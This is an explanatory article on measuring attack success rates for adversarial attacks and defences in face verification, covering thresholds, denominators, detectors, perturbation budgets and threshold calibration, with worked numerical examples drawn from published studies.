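# Attack success rate as a measure of adversarial defences in face verification, and what averaging over attack families hides

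## What happens when a face verification system is attacked and defended?

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, authorise payments and check travellers against their passports. Small, deliberate changes to one photograph, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the system give the wrong answer. Many papers propose defences against these attacks. Researchers usually judge the defences by the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked comparisons that end in the wrong decision the attacker wants. Many run a few attacks, average the rates and rank the defences by the average.

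An attack success rate depends on how the system turns photographs into a decision, how the attacker alters the image, what the attacker knows about the system, and what the defence does to the image before recognition.

### From two photographs to a decision

When a traveller uses an automated gate, the system compares a stored photograph of her, the reference or enrolled image, with a new one taken by a camera, the probe. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) divides the steps after capture into face detection, alignment, processing, feature extraction and matching. A detector, usually one of the neural networks MTCNN or RetinaFace, finds the face. Software then locates a few landmarks, such as the eyes and nose, and rotates, shifts and scales the picture until they line up with fixed positions in a template. Some systems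 also turn a half-profile into a frontal view. The recognition network receives a small square crop, commonly 112 by 112 pixels.

These ordinary steps before recognition form the front end, and they affect accuracy even without an attacker. FaceNet, a recognition network from 2015, scored 98.87% on the standard test set Labeled Faces in the Wild with a fixed central crop and 99.63% with additional face alignment.

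The recognition network converts each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. It is trained to place embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. To compare two embeddings, some systems compute cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high for the same person. Others compute Euclidean distance, which is low for the same person. If every embedding has length one, the two measures carry the same information, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, sets a threshold of 1.432 on squared distance for the widely used network ArcFace, which is equivalent to a cosine threshold of 0.284. Tables of results are easy to misread because a score above the threshold means "same person" if the paper uses cosine similarity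 and "different people" if it uses distance.

The system decides by comparing the similarity of two photographs with the threshold, and it can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Suppose five pairs of photographs of the same person have cosine similarities of 0.71, 0.64, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.30, and five pairs of different people have 0.33, 0.18, 0.09, 0.02 and −0.05. At a threshold of 0.28, the system accepts all five same-person pairs and one different-person pair, so the false non-match rate is 0% and the false match rate is 20%. At 0.36, it rejects all five different-person pairs and one same-person pair, so the false non-match rate is 20% and the false match rate is 0%. No threshold removes both errors here, because one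 different-person pair has a higher similarity (0.33) than one same-person pair (0.30).

Real systems run at much lower rates. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US standards institute NIST, gives one false match in 10,000 attempts and one false non-match in 100,000 as an example of a good trade-off for a phone. Face recognition papers often write "false accept rate" for the false match rate, and "true accept rate" for one minus the false non-match rate. A common practice is to fix the false match rate at, say, 0.1% and use whatever threshold produces it. That threshold can vary for the same network. *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) puts it at 0.28 for ArcFace, while *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) puts it at 0.36 at the same nominal rate.

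### How the attacks work

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong but a human viewer still sees what was there before. In face verification, the attacker has one of two goals. In dodging, which some papers call obfuscation or evasion, the attacker alters an image so that it fails to match another photograph of the same person, for example to get past a watchlist. In impersonation, the attacker alters an image of one person so that it matches a photograph of someone else, for example to unlock that person's phone.

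Yang and colleagues write dodging and impersonation as optimisation problems. Let D(x, r) be the distance between the embeddings of a probe x and a reference r. The dodging attacker looks for an altered probe x′ that makes D(x′, r) as large as possible, and the impersonator looks for one that makes it as small as possible. In both cases, x′ may differ from x by at most ε, the perturbation budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the budget limits the change at every pixel, so a budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 lets no colour value move by more than 8 levels. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker may distribute unevenly across pixels.

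The simplest way to use the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of D, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases the distance fastest, and takes a single step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇D(x, r))

For impersonation, the attacker steps in the opposite direction. FGSM takes little compute, but it relies on a linear approximation of the network over the whole step.

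Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead, recomputing the gradient and clipping the image back inside the budget after each one. It usually starts at a random point within the budget. MI-FGSM, also called MIM, adds momentum: each step follows a running sum of past gradients, which makes the result less dependent on one network and more likely to fool another. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest per-pixel change that dodged ArcFace when the attacker had full access to it. The median was 1.97 levels out of 255 for FGSM, 1.53 for an iterated attack nearly identical to PGD, and 1.62 for MI-FGSM. Momentum did not help here, where the attack did not have to work on another network.

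Generative attacks replace the search with a trained network. In AdvFaces, a generator receives a face and outputs a mask to add to it. During training, a discriminator network penalises results that do not look like real photographs, and a face matcher penalises results whose embedding is too close to the original's or, for impersonation, too far from the target's. Once trained, the generator produces an attack in a single pass, taking about 0.01 seconds, compared with 11.74 seconds for PGD on the same hardware. The changes are concentrated around the eyes, nose and mouth, whereas FGSM and PGD change every pixel. The AdvFaces training loss discourages large masks but does not forbid them, so ε is not a hard limit as it is in FGSM, and two attacks with the same nominal ε may not be equally strong. Other generated attacks transfer makeup onto the face or edit it with a diffusion model, and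 GFLM warps the face's geometry instead of adding noise.

Physical attacks change the scene rather than the image file. The best-known example is a pair of spectacles with an adversarial pattern on the frames. More recently, researchers have projected patterns of light onto the face. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reports, in a study of 50 people, that radio-frequency interference also degrades matching. Its thresholds come from 1,225 comparisons between different people, so the threshold for a false match rate of 0.1% rests on roughly one comparison, and the results at that setting deserve some caution. In what biometrics specialists call presentation attacks, a person holds up a printed photograph, replays a video or wears a silicone mask. These attacks need no adversarial pattern, and testing laboratories measure them with separate rates.

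### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the recognition model, including its architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this. One option is to send the system many images and learn from its answers. This can take a great many queries, and Deb, Zhang and Jain report that one such method needs at least 1,000 for each convincing image. The other option is to build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. AdvFaces uses this second approach, with full access to one face matcher during training and no access to the system under attack. Its inventors call this semi-white-box.

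Attacks transfer very unevenly between face matchers. In the AdvFaces experiments, PGD dodged FaceNet in 99.70% of comparisons, ArcFace in 33.25% and one commercial matcher in 1.49%. AdvFaces reached 99.67%, 64.53% and 60.71% on the same three matchers. A test on FaceNet alone would make the two attacks look equally dangerous.

The attacker's knowledge of the model also affects whether impersonation or dodging is harder. Researchers commonly describe impersonation as harder, and AdvFaces fits that description, with a success rate on ArcFace of 24.30% for impersonation and 64.53% for dodging. But with white-box access, the iterated gradient attack in RobFR, which was run with a cap on the change to each pixel, needed a smaller change for impersonation than for dodging on fourteen of the fifteen undefended models. The thresholds may partly explain this, since a lower similarity threshold makes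 impersonation easier and dodging harder.

"Grey-box" attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. In work on defences, the term usually describes an attacker who knows the recognition model but not the defence in front of it. Papers differ, however, on what "white-box" means. Kilany and Mahfouz include the defence among the things a white-box attacker knows, while Yang and colleagues list the architecture, parameters and gradients of the recognition model and do not mention a defence. A column headed "white-box" may therefore report results for images that researchers made by attacking the recognition model alone and then passed through the defence. That is a much easier test than an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the whole system.

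### Defences that act on the image

Some defences change the recognition model. The main example is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Pre-processing defences leave the model unchanged and transform, clean or screen the image before it reaches the model.

Much of this literature uses "preprocessing" for both the front end and defences. Kilany and Mahfouz, for example, use it for the ordinary handling of pose and lighting and also for defences. Sayed, Kilany and colleagues (2023) present *VeriFace*, a defence that detects and removes perturbations, and list resizing, normalisation, face detection, alignment and noise removal as parts of one preprocessing step. Only the noise removal is meant to counter an attack, but the other steps can weaken one too, which is a good reason to separate their effects when crediting a defence. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*,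 Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) took images altered by MI-FGSM and replaced a plain resize of the whole photograph with a realistic front end that included detection, alignment and cropping. Dodging success fell from 54.8% to 24.3% without any added defence.

Fixed transformations apply the same rule to every image and are not trained on particular attacks. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, which may also remove the perturbation. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. Wavelet denoising separates the image into coarse and fine layers and shrinks the weak signals in the fine ones. Principal component analysis rebuilds the image from the patterns that account for most of the variation among faces and drops the remainder, on the assumption that it contains the perturbation. Total variation minimisation, which VeriFace also uses, smooths small fluctuations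 and is designed to preserve edges.

Bit-depth reduction, for example, can erase an attacker's change to an image or enlarge it. It cuts 256 brightness levels to 8 by grouping them into bins 32 levels wide. If an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 104, the change disappears because both values fall in the bin from 96 to 127. But raising a pixel from 94 to 98 moves it into the next bin, so a change of 4 levels becomes a change of 32.

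In the RobFR tests of 2020, an iterated gradient attack aimed at dodging needed a median change per pixel of 1.06 to 1.78 levels out of 255 against undefended models, depending on the model. The median rose to 2.00 with bit-depth reduction, 2.77 with JPEG compression and 4.56 with random resizing and padding. Adversarial training with PGD raised it to 10.34, but accuracy on clean images was then 91.3%, compared with 99.4% to 99.6% with the transformations. The transformations therefore forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes, but a change of 4 or 5 levels is still difficult to see.

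A learned purifier is a network meant to undo the perturbation. The engineer trains it on pairs of images, one attacked and one clean, until its output for the attacked image resembles the clean one. VeriFace first removes some of the high-frequency noise with total variation minimisation, then applies such a network. A purifier may learn to undo only the perturbations in its training set.

Purifiers based on diffusion models are not trained on attacks. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into natural images step by step. The defence adds enough random noise to the suspect image to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of diffusion-based attacks and defences, one such method, DiffPure, has become the standard diffusion-based defence for images. The amount of noise is hard to choose for faces,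 because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes the details that distinguish one person from another.

In privacy research, people alter their own photographs to avoid unwanted recognition, so successful dodging counts as "protection" and purification is a threat to it. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) belongs to this line of work. The measurements are the same as in research on defences, but here a high attack success rate is a good result.

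A detector is a classifier that estimates whether someone has tampered with an image. It does not repair the image, but the system can reject a suspect one or process it differently. FaceGuard sends images with a low suspicion score straight to recognition and passes the others through a purifier first, because purifying every image can distort those nobody has tampered with and raise the false non-match rate. Detectors can also fail on attacks they were not trained on. A simple detector that Deb, Liu and Jain trained on FGSM images failed to recognise images made with PGD, even though PGD is little more than FGSM repeated. FaceGuard therefore generates its own varied attacks during training.

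For the complete system, they report that ArcFace, at a false match rate of 0.1%, accepted 34.27% of genuine pairs under attack without a defence and 77.46% with the purifier. The false non-match rate under attack therefore fell from about 66% to about 23%. The undefended figure matches, to within rounding, the unweighted mean of the results for six attacks, which vary widely. Undefended ArcFace accepted 70.05% of genuine pairs under SemanticAdv but only 0.17% under AdvFaces, although both attacks concentrate on the eyes, nose and mouth.

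## How is attack success rate calculated?

For each attacked pair of photographs, the researcher checks whether the system made the wrong decision the attacker wanted. The indicator function 1[condition] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, so adding it up over all pairs counts the successes.

Let s(x′, r) be the similarity between an altered probe x′ and a reference r, τ the threshold, and N the number of attacked pairs. Dodging succeeds if the similarity falls below the threshold:

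ASR (dodging) = (1/N) · Σ 1[s(x′ᵢ, rᵢ) < τ]

Impersonation succeeds if the similarity reaches the threshold:

ASR (impersonation) = (1/N) · Σ 1[s(x′ᵢ, rᵢ) ≥ τ]

AdvFaces (Deb et al., 2019) uses these two formulas, and RobFR (Yang et al.) combines them into one. RobFR codes both the system's decision and the truth as 1 for "same person" and 0 for "different people", then counts the pairs for which the decision doesn't match the truth after the attack.

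Dodging success is the false non-match rate on attacked same-person pairs, and impersonation success is the false match rate on attacked different-person pairs. Readers can therefore convert results that papers report under other names into attack success rates. For example, Deb and colleagues report true accept rates under attack for FaceGuard, and subtracting each from 100% gives the dodging success rate.

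### What counts as a pair

The formulas don't specify which photograph serves as the reference. Parlayıcı and colleagues follow a common practice in privacy research and compare each altered photograph with its original. Before the attack the two files are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1 and the system cannot get the pair wrong. In real use the two photographs differ, and the system rejects some genuine pairs even without an attack.

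In a stricter test on 142 people, the same researchers compared each altered image with all the other photographs of its subject (one to nine per person) and counted a dodge as successful only if none matched. This is closer to the situation of someone who already has several photographs in a database.

The number of photographs per person also affects the weighting. The AdvFaces dodging rates come from 484,514 comparisons, restricted to people with at least two images. If a researcher attacks every photograph and compares it with every other photograph of the same person, someone with ten photographs contributes 90 comparisons and someone with two contributes 2. The result then depends heavily on a few people with many photographs, and the comparisons are far from independent. One alternative is to compute a rate for each group and average the rates, as Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025)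 do for each class of vehicle in *SAIPAS*, a simulated attack on vehicle recognition in radar images.

### Which pairs go in the denominator

Papers report attack success rates using at least three different denominators. Suppose a researcher tests a defended system on 1,000 same-person pairs. The system wrongly rejects 30 pairs without an attack and 100 under a dodging attack, including the original 30. Without the defence, the same attack succeeded on 800 pairs. With the defence in place, it still succeeds on 90 of those 800.

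| What the researcher divides by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All attacked pairs | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Pairs the defended system accepted before the attack | 70 / 970 | 7.2% |
| Attacks that beat the undefended system | 90 / 800 | 11.25% |
| All attacked pairs, minus the clean error | 10% − 3% | 7 points |

All four figures describe the same experiment.

The rate over all attacked pairs is the share of attempts after which the dodger goes unrecognised. It includes the 30 pairs on which he would have gone unrecognised without the attack. Yang et al. and Deb et al. both divide by all attacked pairs.

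Dividing by the initially correct pairs removes those 30 and isolates the effect of the attack. This denominator is more common in work on image classification. Lemeire and colleagues call the result the "fooling rate" and note that other papers call it the attack success rate, and that an early one called it the error rate. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended classifiers, prefers this denominator because models differ in their accuracy on clean images, and counting clean errors would mix that difference with robustness.

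The 11.25% is the share of originally successful attacks that still succeed with the defence in place. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) uses the same denominator but counts the attacks that the defence stops. Its "defence rate" is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets right with the defence, among those it got wrong without it. In the example that is 710 of 800, or 88.75%. Up to 30 of the 90 remaining successes may be pairs that the defended system rejects even without an attack, and the 11.25% doesn't separate these from the rest. It also leaves out 10 of the 100 rejections under attack, because the attack on those pairs failed when there was no defence. A defence that lowers the similarity of genuine pairs could add many more such rejections without changing the 11.25%.

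Subtracting the clean error gives the number of additional failures per 100 attempts. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* also compares errors with and without the attack, but separately for each person. An attack on a person counts as successful if their false non-match rate rises at all under interference. A rise from 2% to 3% therefore counts as much as a rise from 2% to 90%, so a high share of successful attacks does not necessarily mean that many comparisons failed.

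### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Suppose a second defence, tested on the same 1,000 pairs, wrongly rejects 60 without an attack and 120 under attack, including the original 60. Its attack success rate is 12% over all attacked pairs, worse than the first defence's 10%, but 6.4% (60/940) over the pairs it accepted before the attack, better than the first defence's 7.2%.

The second defence wrongly rejects more genuine users both with and without an attack, yet it scores better on the second calculation because that calculation excludes the 60 pairs it rejects without an attack. Those pairs are also likely to be borderline ones, whose similarity an attacker could most easily have pushed below the threshold, so excluding them makes the remaining set easier to defend. The reasoning in *RobustBlack* is sound when the model causes the clean errors and the researcher wants to know what the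 attack adds. It works less well for a pre-processing defence, which may itself have caused the clean errors.

Let A be the share of pairs that the system decides correctly before the attack, and q the success rate over those pairs. If every initially wrong pair stays wrong, the success rate over all attacked pairs exceeds q by

(1 − A) · (1 − q)

For the first defence, the gap is 0.03 × 0.928, or 2.8 points. The gap is wider when q is small, so the choice of denominator matters more for good defences than for poor ones. It also matters much more for dodging than for impersonation. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the two impersonation rates can differ by at most about a tenth of a point. For dodging, the limit is the false non-match rate, which is often several per cent, especially with a defence that degrades the image.

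### The link with robust accuracy

Many papers on defences report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of inputs that the system still decides correctly under attack. Of N pairs, the system decides A·N correctly before the attack. The attack turns a share q of those into errors and leaves A·N·(1 − q) correct. Dividing by N gives

robust accuracy = A · (1 − q)

In the example, robust accuracy is 0.97 × (1 − 70/970), or 90%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for image classifiers. One minus robust accuracy is always the success rate over all attacked pairs. It equals the rate over initially correct pairs only if clean accuracy is 100%, as *RobustBlack* also points out. An attack success rate of 10%, derived from a robust accuracy of 90%, may therefore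 describe the same result as another paper's 7.2%, calculated over initially correct pairs.

The identity assumes that no initially wrong pair becomes right under attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ensure this by attacking only the images that the classifier got right and counting all the others as wrong. Without such a rule, the assumption can fail. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers 36 models and 19 attacks. For some attacks, only the altered images were available, so the paper estimated the success rate using a separate set of similar clean images. In a check, this method understated the true rate by 3.09 points on average, because some images that a model had misclassified became correct under attack and offset some of the successful attacks.

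The same thing can happen in the face example. Suppose the defended system still rejects 100 pairs under attack, but only 25 of the original 30 are among them and the other 5 now match. The attack has caused 75 new rejections, so the true rate is 75/970, or 7.7%. Someone who knows only the two totals would still calculate 7.2%. A dodging attack lowers similarity, so such reversals should be rare if the attacker has good gradients. They are more likely with a randomised defence, which can accept a pair on one run and reject it on the next. To calculate the rate correctly, researchers need to record the decision on every pair before and after the attack.

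In ordinary classification, robust accuracy counts only correct answers, but some face papers use the term more loosely. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) tests a diffusion-based purifier on 1,000 celebrity photographs that a PGD attack had altered to match another person. On ArcFace, robust accuracy rises from 0% without a defence to 86.8% with the purifier, which means impersonation success falls from 100% to 13.2%. The defence's stated aim is to keep the similarity to the target below the threshold, so an image that no longer matched anyone, even the person photographed, would meet it.

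*RobustBlack* uses a stricter measure, robust accuracy, which it defines as the share of inputs that the model gets right under every permitted perturbation. Researchers usually can't compute this because there are far too many perturbations to check, so they estimate it by running an attack. The attack may miss perturbations that would succeed, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and the measured success rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

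### What to do with rejected images

A system with a detector can withhold a decision instead of returning "same person" or "different people". An undetected face has a similar effect because the recognition model never receives a usable crop.

A refusal is a failure for an impersonator, since the phone he wants to unlock stays locked, but it may be a success for a dodger. If a camera is searching a crowd for people on a watchlist and the software discards the dodger's image, he walks past as he would after a failed match. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore count an undetected face as a successful dodge. At a staffed border gate, however, a refusal may bring an officer over to check his passport, in which case he gains nothing.

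Suppose a detector flags 600 of 1,000 attacked images and passes the other 400 to the recognition model, which makes the decision the attacker wants on 90 of them. For impersonation, the success rate is 9%. For dodging, it is also 9% if an officer examines every flagged image, but 69% if the system discards them, because 690 of the 1,000 attempts then end without a match. Leaving the flagged images out of the denominator gives 90/400, or 22.5%, which measures how often attacks that pass the detector succeed against the recognition model.

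When a system can refuse images, its error rate is also no longer one minus its accuracy. In the dodging version of this example, the system correctly matches 310 images, wrongly fails to match 90 and refuses 600, so its accuracy under attack is 31% and its error rate is 9%. *GAT* (2019), which proposes a classifier that can reject inputs, reports the error rate for this reason and counts every rejected attack as properly handled. That convention suits impersonation, but it holds for dodging only if someone follows up the rejections.

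Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, gave this kind of error rate a name, the adversarial success rate under detection (ASRD). They calculate it as

ASRD = detector's miss rate × success rate without the detector

The miss rate is the share of attacked images that the detector fails to flag. Multiplying it by the attack success rate without the detector gives the exact success rate with the detector if the researcher measures the miss rate only on successful attacks. If the sample also includes failed attacks, which may be easier or harder to detect, the result is an approximation.

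A detector can change the order of the attacks completely. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, tested a simple detector that looks for traces of tampering in the frequencies of an image. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, four attacks had near-perfect success rates against the unprotected classifier. With one version of the detector, they fared very differently:

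| Attack | Success without detector | Success under detection |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.27% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini & Wagner | 100% | 42.67% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |

AutoAttack runs several attacks in sequence and may use the whole perturbation budget. DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner look for the smallest change that works, which leaves less for a detector to find. All four are standard attacks that are not designed to evade the detector, so the zeros do not show that the detector would stop an attacker who knew about it.

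Success under detection also leaves out false alarms. The F1 scores in the same results combine missed attacks with false alarms, so the false alarm rate can be worked out from them. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector flagged about 8% of the clean images in the AutoAttack test and 42% in the DeepFool test. It flagged only 47% of the attacked images in the DeepFool test, so it did little better than guessing there. The 53.33% in the table therefore makes the detector look more useful than it was.

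If rejected images count as failed attacks, a system that rejects every image has an attack success rate of zero. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) shows formally that a classifier that always abstains has no adversarial error but the largest possible error on clean inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, excludes such systems by counting a defence as robust on an image only if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every permitted alteration of it.

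That still allows the defence to accept a clean photograph and refuse a copy with a barely noticeable change, which might be only camera noise. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) makes the penalty for a refusal depend on the size of the change. In one version, refusing an image counts as a full error if the change is smaller than a chosen fraction of the budget, and as no error if it is larger. Varying the fraction from 0 to 1 produces a curve of error rates. A detector that rejects only large, obvious perturbations and one that rejects the slightest disturbance can have the same success rate under detection but very different curves.

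### One budget is one point on a curve

Success rates also depend on how much the attacker may change the image. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on 300 photographs at six budgets and measured dodging success on undefended models, averaged over four recognition networks:

| Budget (levels out of 255) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging success | 3.2% | 25.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |

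The attack looks harmless at 8 levels and almost unstoppable at 32, and differences between systems are hard to see at either end of the range. When the researchers passed the same images through a realistic front end, the success rate fell by 2.7 points at 8 levels, 22.2 points at 16 and 5.2 points at 32. The average change in cosine similarity was nearly constant, at 0.030, 0.037 and 0.028. At 8 levels the attack rarely succeeded to begin with, so its success rate could not fall much. At 32, most images were so far below the threshold that a small recovery in similarity did not bring them back above it. How useful a defence with a similar effect seemed would therefore depend on the budget used in the test.

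One remedy is to report the whole curve. Yang and colleagues do not run a separate attack at every budget. For each pair they use a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, ε*. The success rate at any budget ε is then the share of pairs whose smallest successful budget is no larger:

ASR(ε) = (1/N) · Σ 1[ε*ᵢ ≤ ε]

With all pairs in the denominator, the curve starts at the clean error rate, because the attack doesn't need to change a pair the system already gets wrong. In the 1,000-pair example, it would start at 3%.

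The median of ε* summarises the curve as the budget at which half the attacks succeed. It doesn't saturate near 0% or 100%, as a success rate at a fixed budget can, but it hides the spread. Two defences can both have a median of 3 levels even if one withstands attacks on every pair up to 2.5 levels and the other fails on 30% of pairs at half a level. The second gives much weaker protection to people whose photographs are in that 30%.

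Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use another percentile, reporting the smallest distortion at which 90% of attacks succeed, measured as the mean squared change per pixel. For one vegetable seed classifier using images 64 pixels wide, the figure was 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ without a defence and 2.11 × 10⁻⁶ with JPEG compression. Both correspond to a typical change of about a third of one brightness level, so compression made little practical difference. The 90% mark depends on the images that are hardest to attack, so a defender concerned about the easiest targets would learn more from the 10% mark.

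Researchers also use the area under a curve of robust accuracy against budget, where a larger area means a more robust system. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, object that this area depends on clean accuracy. At each budget, the curve's height is A · (1 − q), where A is the clean accuracy. If two systems have the same q at every budget but clean accuracies of 97% and 94%, the second has an area about 3% smaller, even though the attack reduced both systems' accuracy by the same proportion.

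This is a serious problem for comparing attacks or studying how easily models fail under attack. It matters less to someone choosing a defence to install, because the defence's errors on clean inputs affect them too. Dividing the area by A would remove the dependence, but it would bring back the problem with initially correct pairs, since a defence could improve its score by rejecting borderline pairs from the start.

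AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, is mainly meant to rank attacks, which it does by comparing them on the same model. At each budget it takes the best result that any attack achieved, joins these results into a single curve, and scores each attack by how close its own curve comes to that one. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better at any budget. The tests cover 102 attacks and show that scores can depend heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, one implementation of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9%, while another library's implementation scored 26%. A defence tested with the second would have looked stronger only because that implementation was weaker.

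These curves are hard to draw for an attack without a hard limit on how much it changes the image. For AdvFaces, Deb and colleagues trained one generator for dodging with a nominal ε of 3 and another for impersonation with a nominal ε of 8. Each generator produces a single success rate on a given system, so drawing a curve would require training a new generator for every setting.

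## How do the threshold and the image pipeline change the rate?

For the same attacked photographs and the same recognition model, the success rate depends on the threshold and on how the system crops and resizes each photograph before recognition. Changing either can move the rate by tens of percentage points, even with no defence in place.

### Setting a threshold

To set a threshold, a researcher chooses a false match rate and looks for the similarity that produces it. She takes clean photographs of different people, compares them in pairs and obtains L similarities. For a false match rate of α, the threshold τ must satisfy

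(1/L) · Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ τ] ≤ α

The evaluator chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the false match rate within the target, since a higher one would reject more genuine pairs than necessary. With 10,000 impostor pairs and a target of 0.1%, ten pairs may match, so the threshold lies just above the eleventh-highest similarity.

The threshold depends on the few pairs of strangers whose embeddings are closest. Comparing 500 photographs with one another gives 124,750 pairs. At a false match rate of 1%, about 1,247 of them lie above the threshold, but at 0.01% only about 12 do.

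These pairs are not independent, because each photograph appears in 499 of them. Someone who resembles many other people raises many of the scores at once. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, studied this problem on photographs of birds, cars, products and landmarks, though not on faces. If there are m photographs of different individuals, the relative standard error of the false match rate is

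√[ 4(m − 2)κ / (m(m − 1)) + 2(1 − α) / (m(m − 1)α) ]

κ measures how much individuals differ in how often they falsely match others. It is 0 if they are all alike and 1 if the standard deviation of their personal rates equals the mean. With 500 photographs and a target of 1%, the error is 2.8% of the target if κ is 0 and 9.4% if κ is 1. In Khazem's tests, thresholds set in the ordinary way produced false match rates up to 2.87 times the intended rate. For this reason, *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) treats its calibrated rate as a description of the sample and attaches no binomial confidence interval to it.

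Using more pairs to set a threshold does not help if the images don't represent the faces the system will compare. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, set thresholds for one small recognition model on two collections of computer-generated faces, using 100 million different-person pairs from each. For a false match rate of 0.1%, the first collection gave a threshold of 0.492 and the second gave 0.640. Applying the first threshold to the second collection produced a false match rate of 2.39%, about 24 times the target.

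The choice of threshold also changed the success rate of an attack. Apila tested 2,175 morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. At a threshold of 0.492, 73.4% of the morphs matched both contributors, and at 0.640, 13.6% did. Both tests used the same model, morphs and nominal false match rate.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) is more careful than most work in this area. It sets a separate threshold for every combination of dataset, recognition network and transformation of the embeddings, using people who do not appear in the test. It then keeps that threshold fixed and reports both the false match rate and the number of false matches on the test data. The target false match rate is 0.01% whenever there are at least 10,000 different-person pairs. With only 10,000, the threshold depends on a single pair, so it is useful to have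 the count as well as the rate.

Researchers often cannot calibrate the thresholds of commercial systems on their own photographs. *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) did so for four open-source systems but used the vendors' recommended thresholds for two commercial ones. Those thresholds may be wrong for the test photographs. When Parlayıcı and colleagues compared 300 pairs of different people on the commercial service Face++, 1.7% (about five pairs) matched at the threshold documented for a 0.1% false match rate. With so few matches, the confidence interval is wide, from 0.5% to 3.8%, but even its lower end is five times the documented rate.

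A threshold is also specific to how photographs are cropped, because the recognition model produces a different embedding for each crop of the same photograph. *The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification* (2017) compared seven ways of cropping and aligning faces on clean images, and found that a loose aligned crop gave slightly higher accuracy than a tight one. Whole photographs of different people tend to have higher similarities than aligned crops, because the background and framing are often alike. A system that receives whole photographs therefore needs a higher threshold to keep the same false match rate.

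The number of reference photographs matters too. If the system accepts a person who matches any one of nine references, a stranger has nine chances to match. To hold the false match rate at 1%, Parlayıcı and colleagues had to raise the threshold for one network from 0.228 with one reference to 0.322 with nine.

### What happens with a borrowed threshold

Suppose a system receives whole photographs and gives ten pairs of different people similarity scores of 0.45, 0.38, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24, 0.20, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.40 gives a false match rate of 10%. Suppose a researcher instead copies a threshold of 0.30 from a paper that used aligned crops.

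He then runs two attacks. The dodging attack leaves five same-person pairs with similarities of 0.52, 0.37, 0.34, 0.27 and 0.18. The impersonation attack leaves five different-person pairs with similarities of 0.47, 0.36, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.21.

| Threshold | False match rate | Dodging success | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, set on whole photographs | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.30, copied from aligned crops | 30% | 40% | 60% |

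A lower similarity threshold makes dodging harder and impersonation easier, so a copied threshold that is too low understates the success rate of dodging and overstates that of impersonation. If the system uses distance instead of similarity, a threshold that is too high has the same effect.

Parlayıcı and colleagues found this mistake throughout research on facial privacy, where the attackers are people protecting their own photographs and a high success rate is the aim.

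The researchers surveyed thirteen methods published between 2021 and 2026, reading the released code where it was available. Seven methods feed the whole photograph to the recognition model, and four crop it to the box that a face detector returns. Only one, TIP-IM from 2021, detects and aligns the face. The remaining paper does not document its preprocessing. The code for *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* uses both inputs, cropping to the detector's box for impersonation but using the whole photograph for dodging.

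Ten of the thirteen nevertheless use the same four thresholds, one for each of four recognition networks. The earliest copy the researchers could date is in the July 2021 code for Adv-Makeup, an attack that adds adversarial eye shadow. Seven later projects repeat the values to six decimal places, and none of the papers explains where the thresholds came from.

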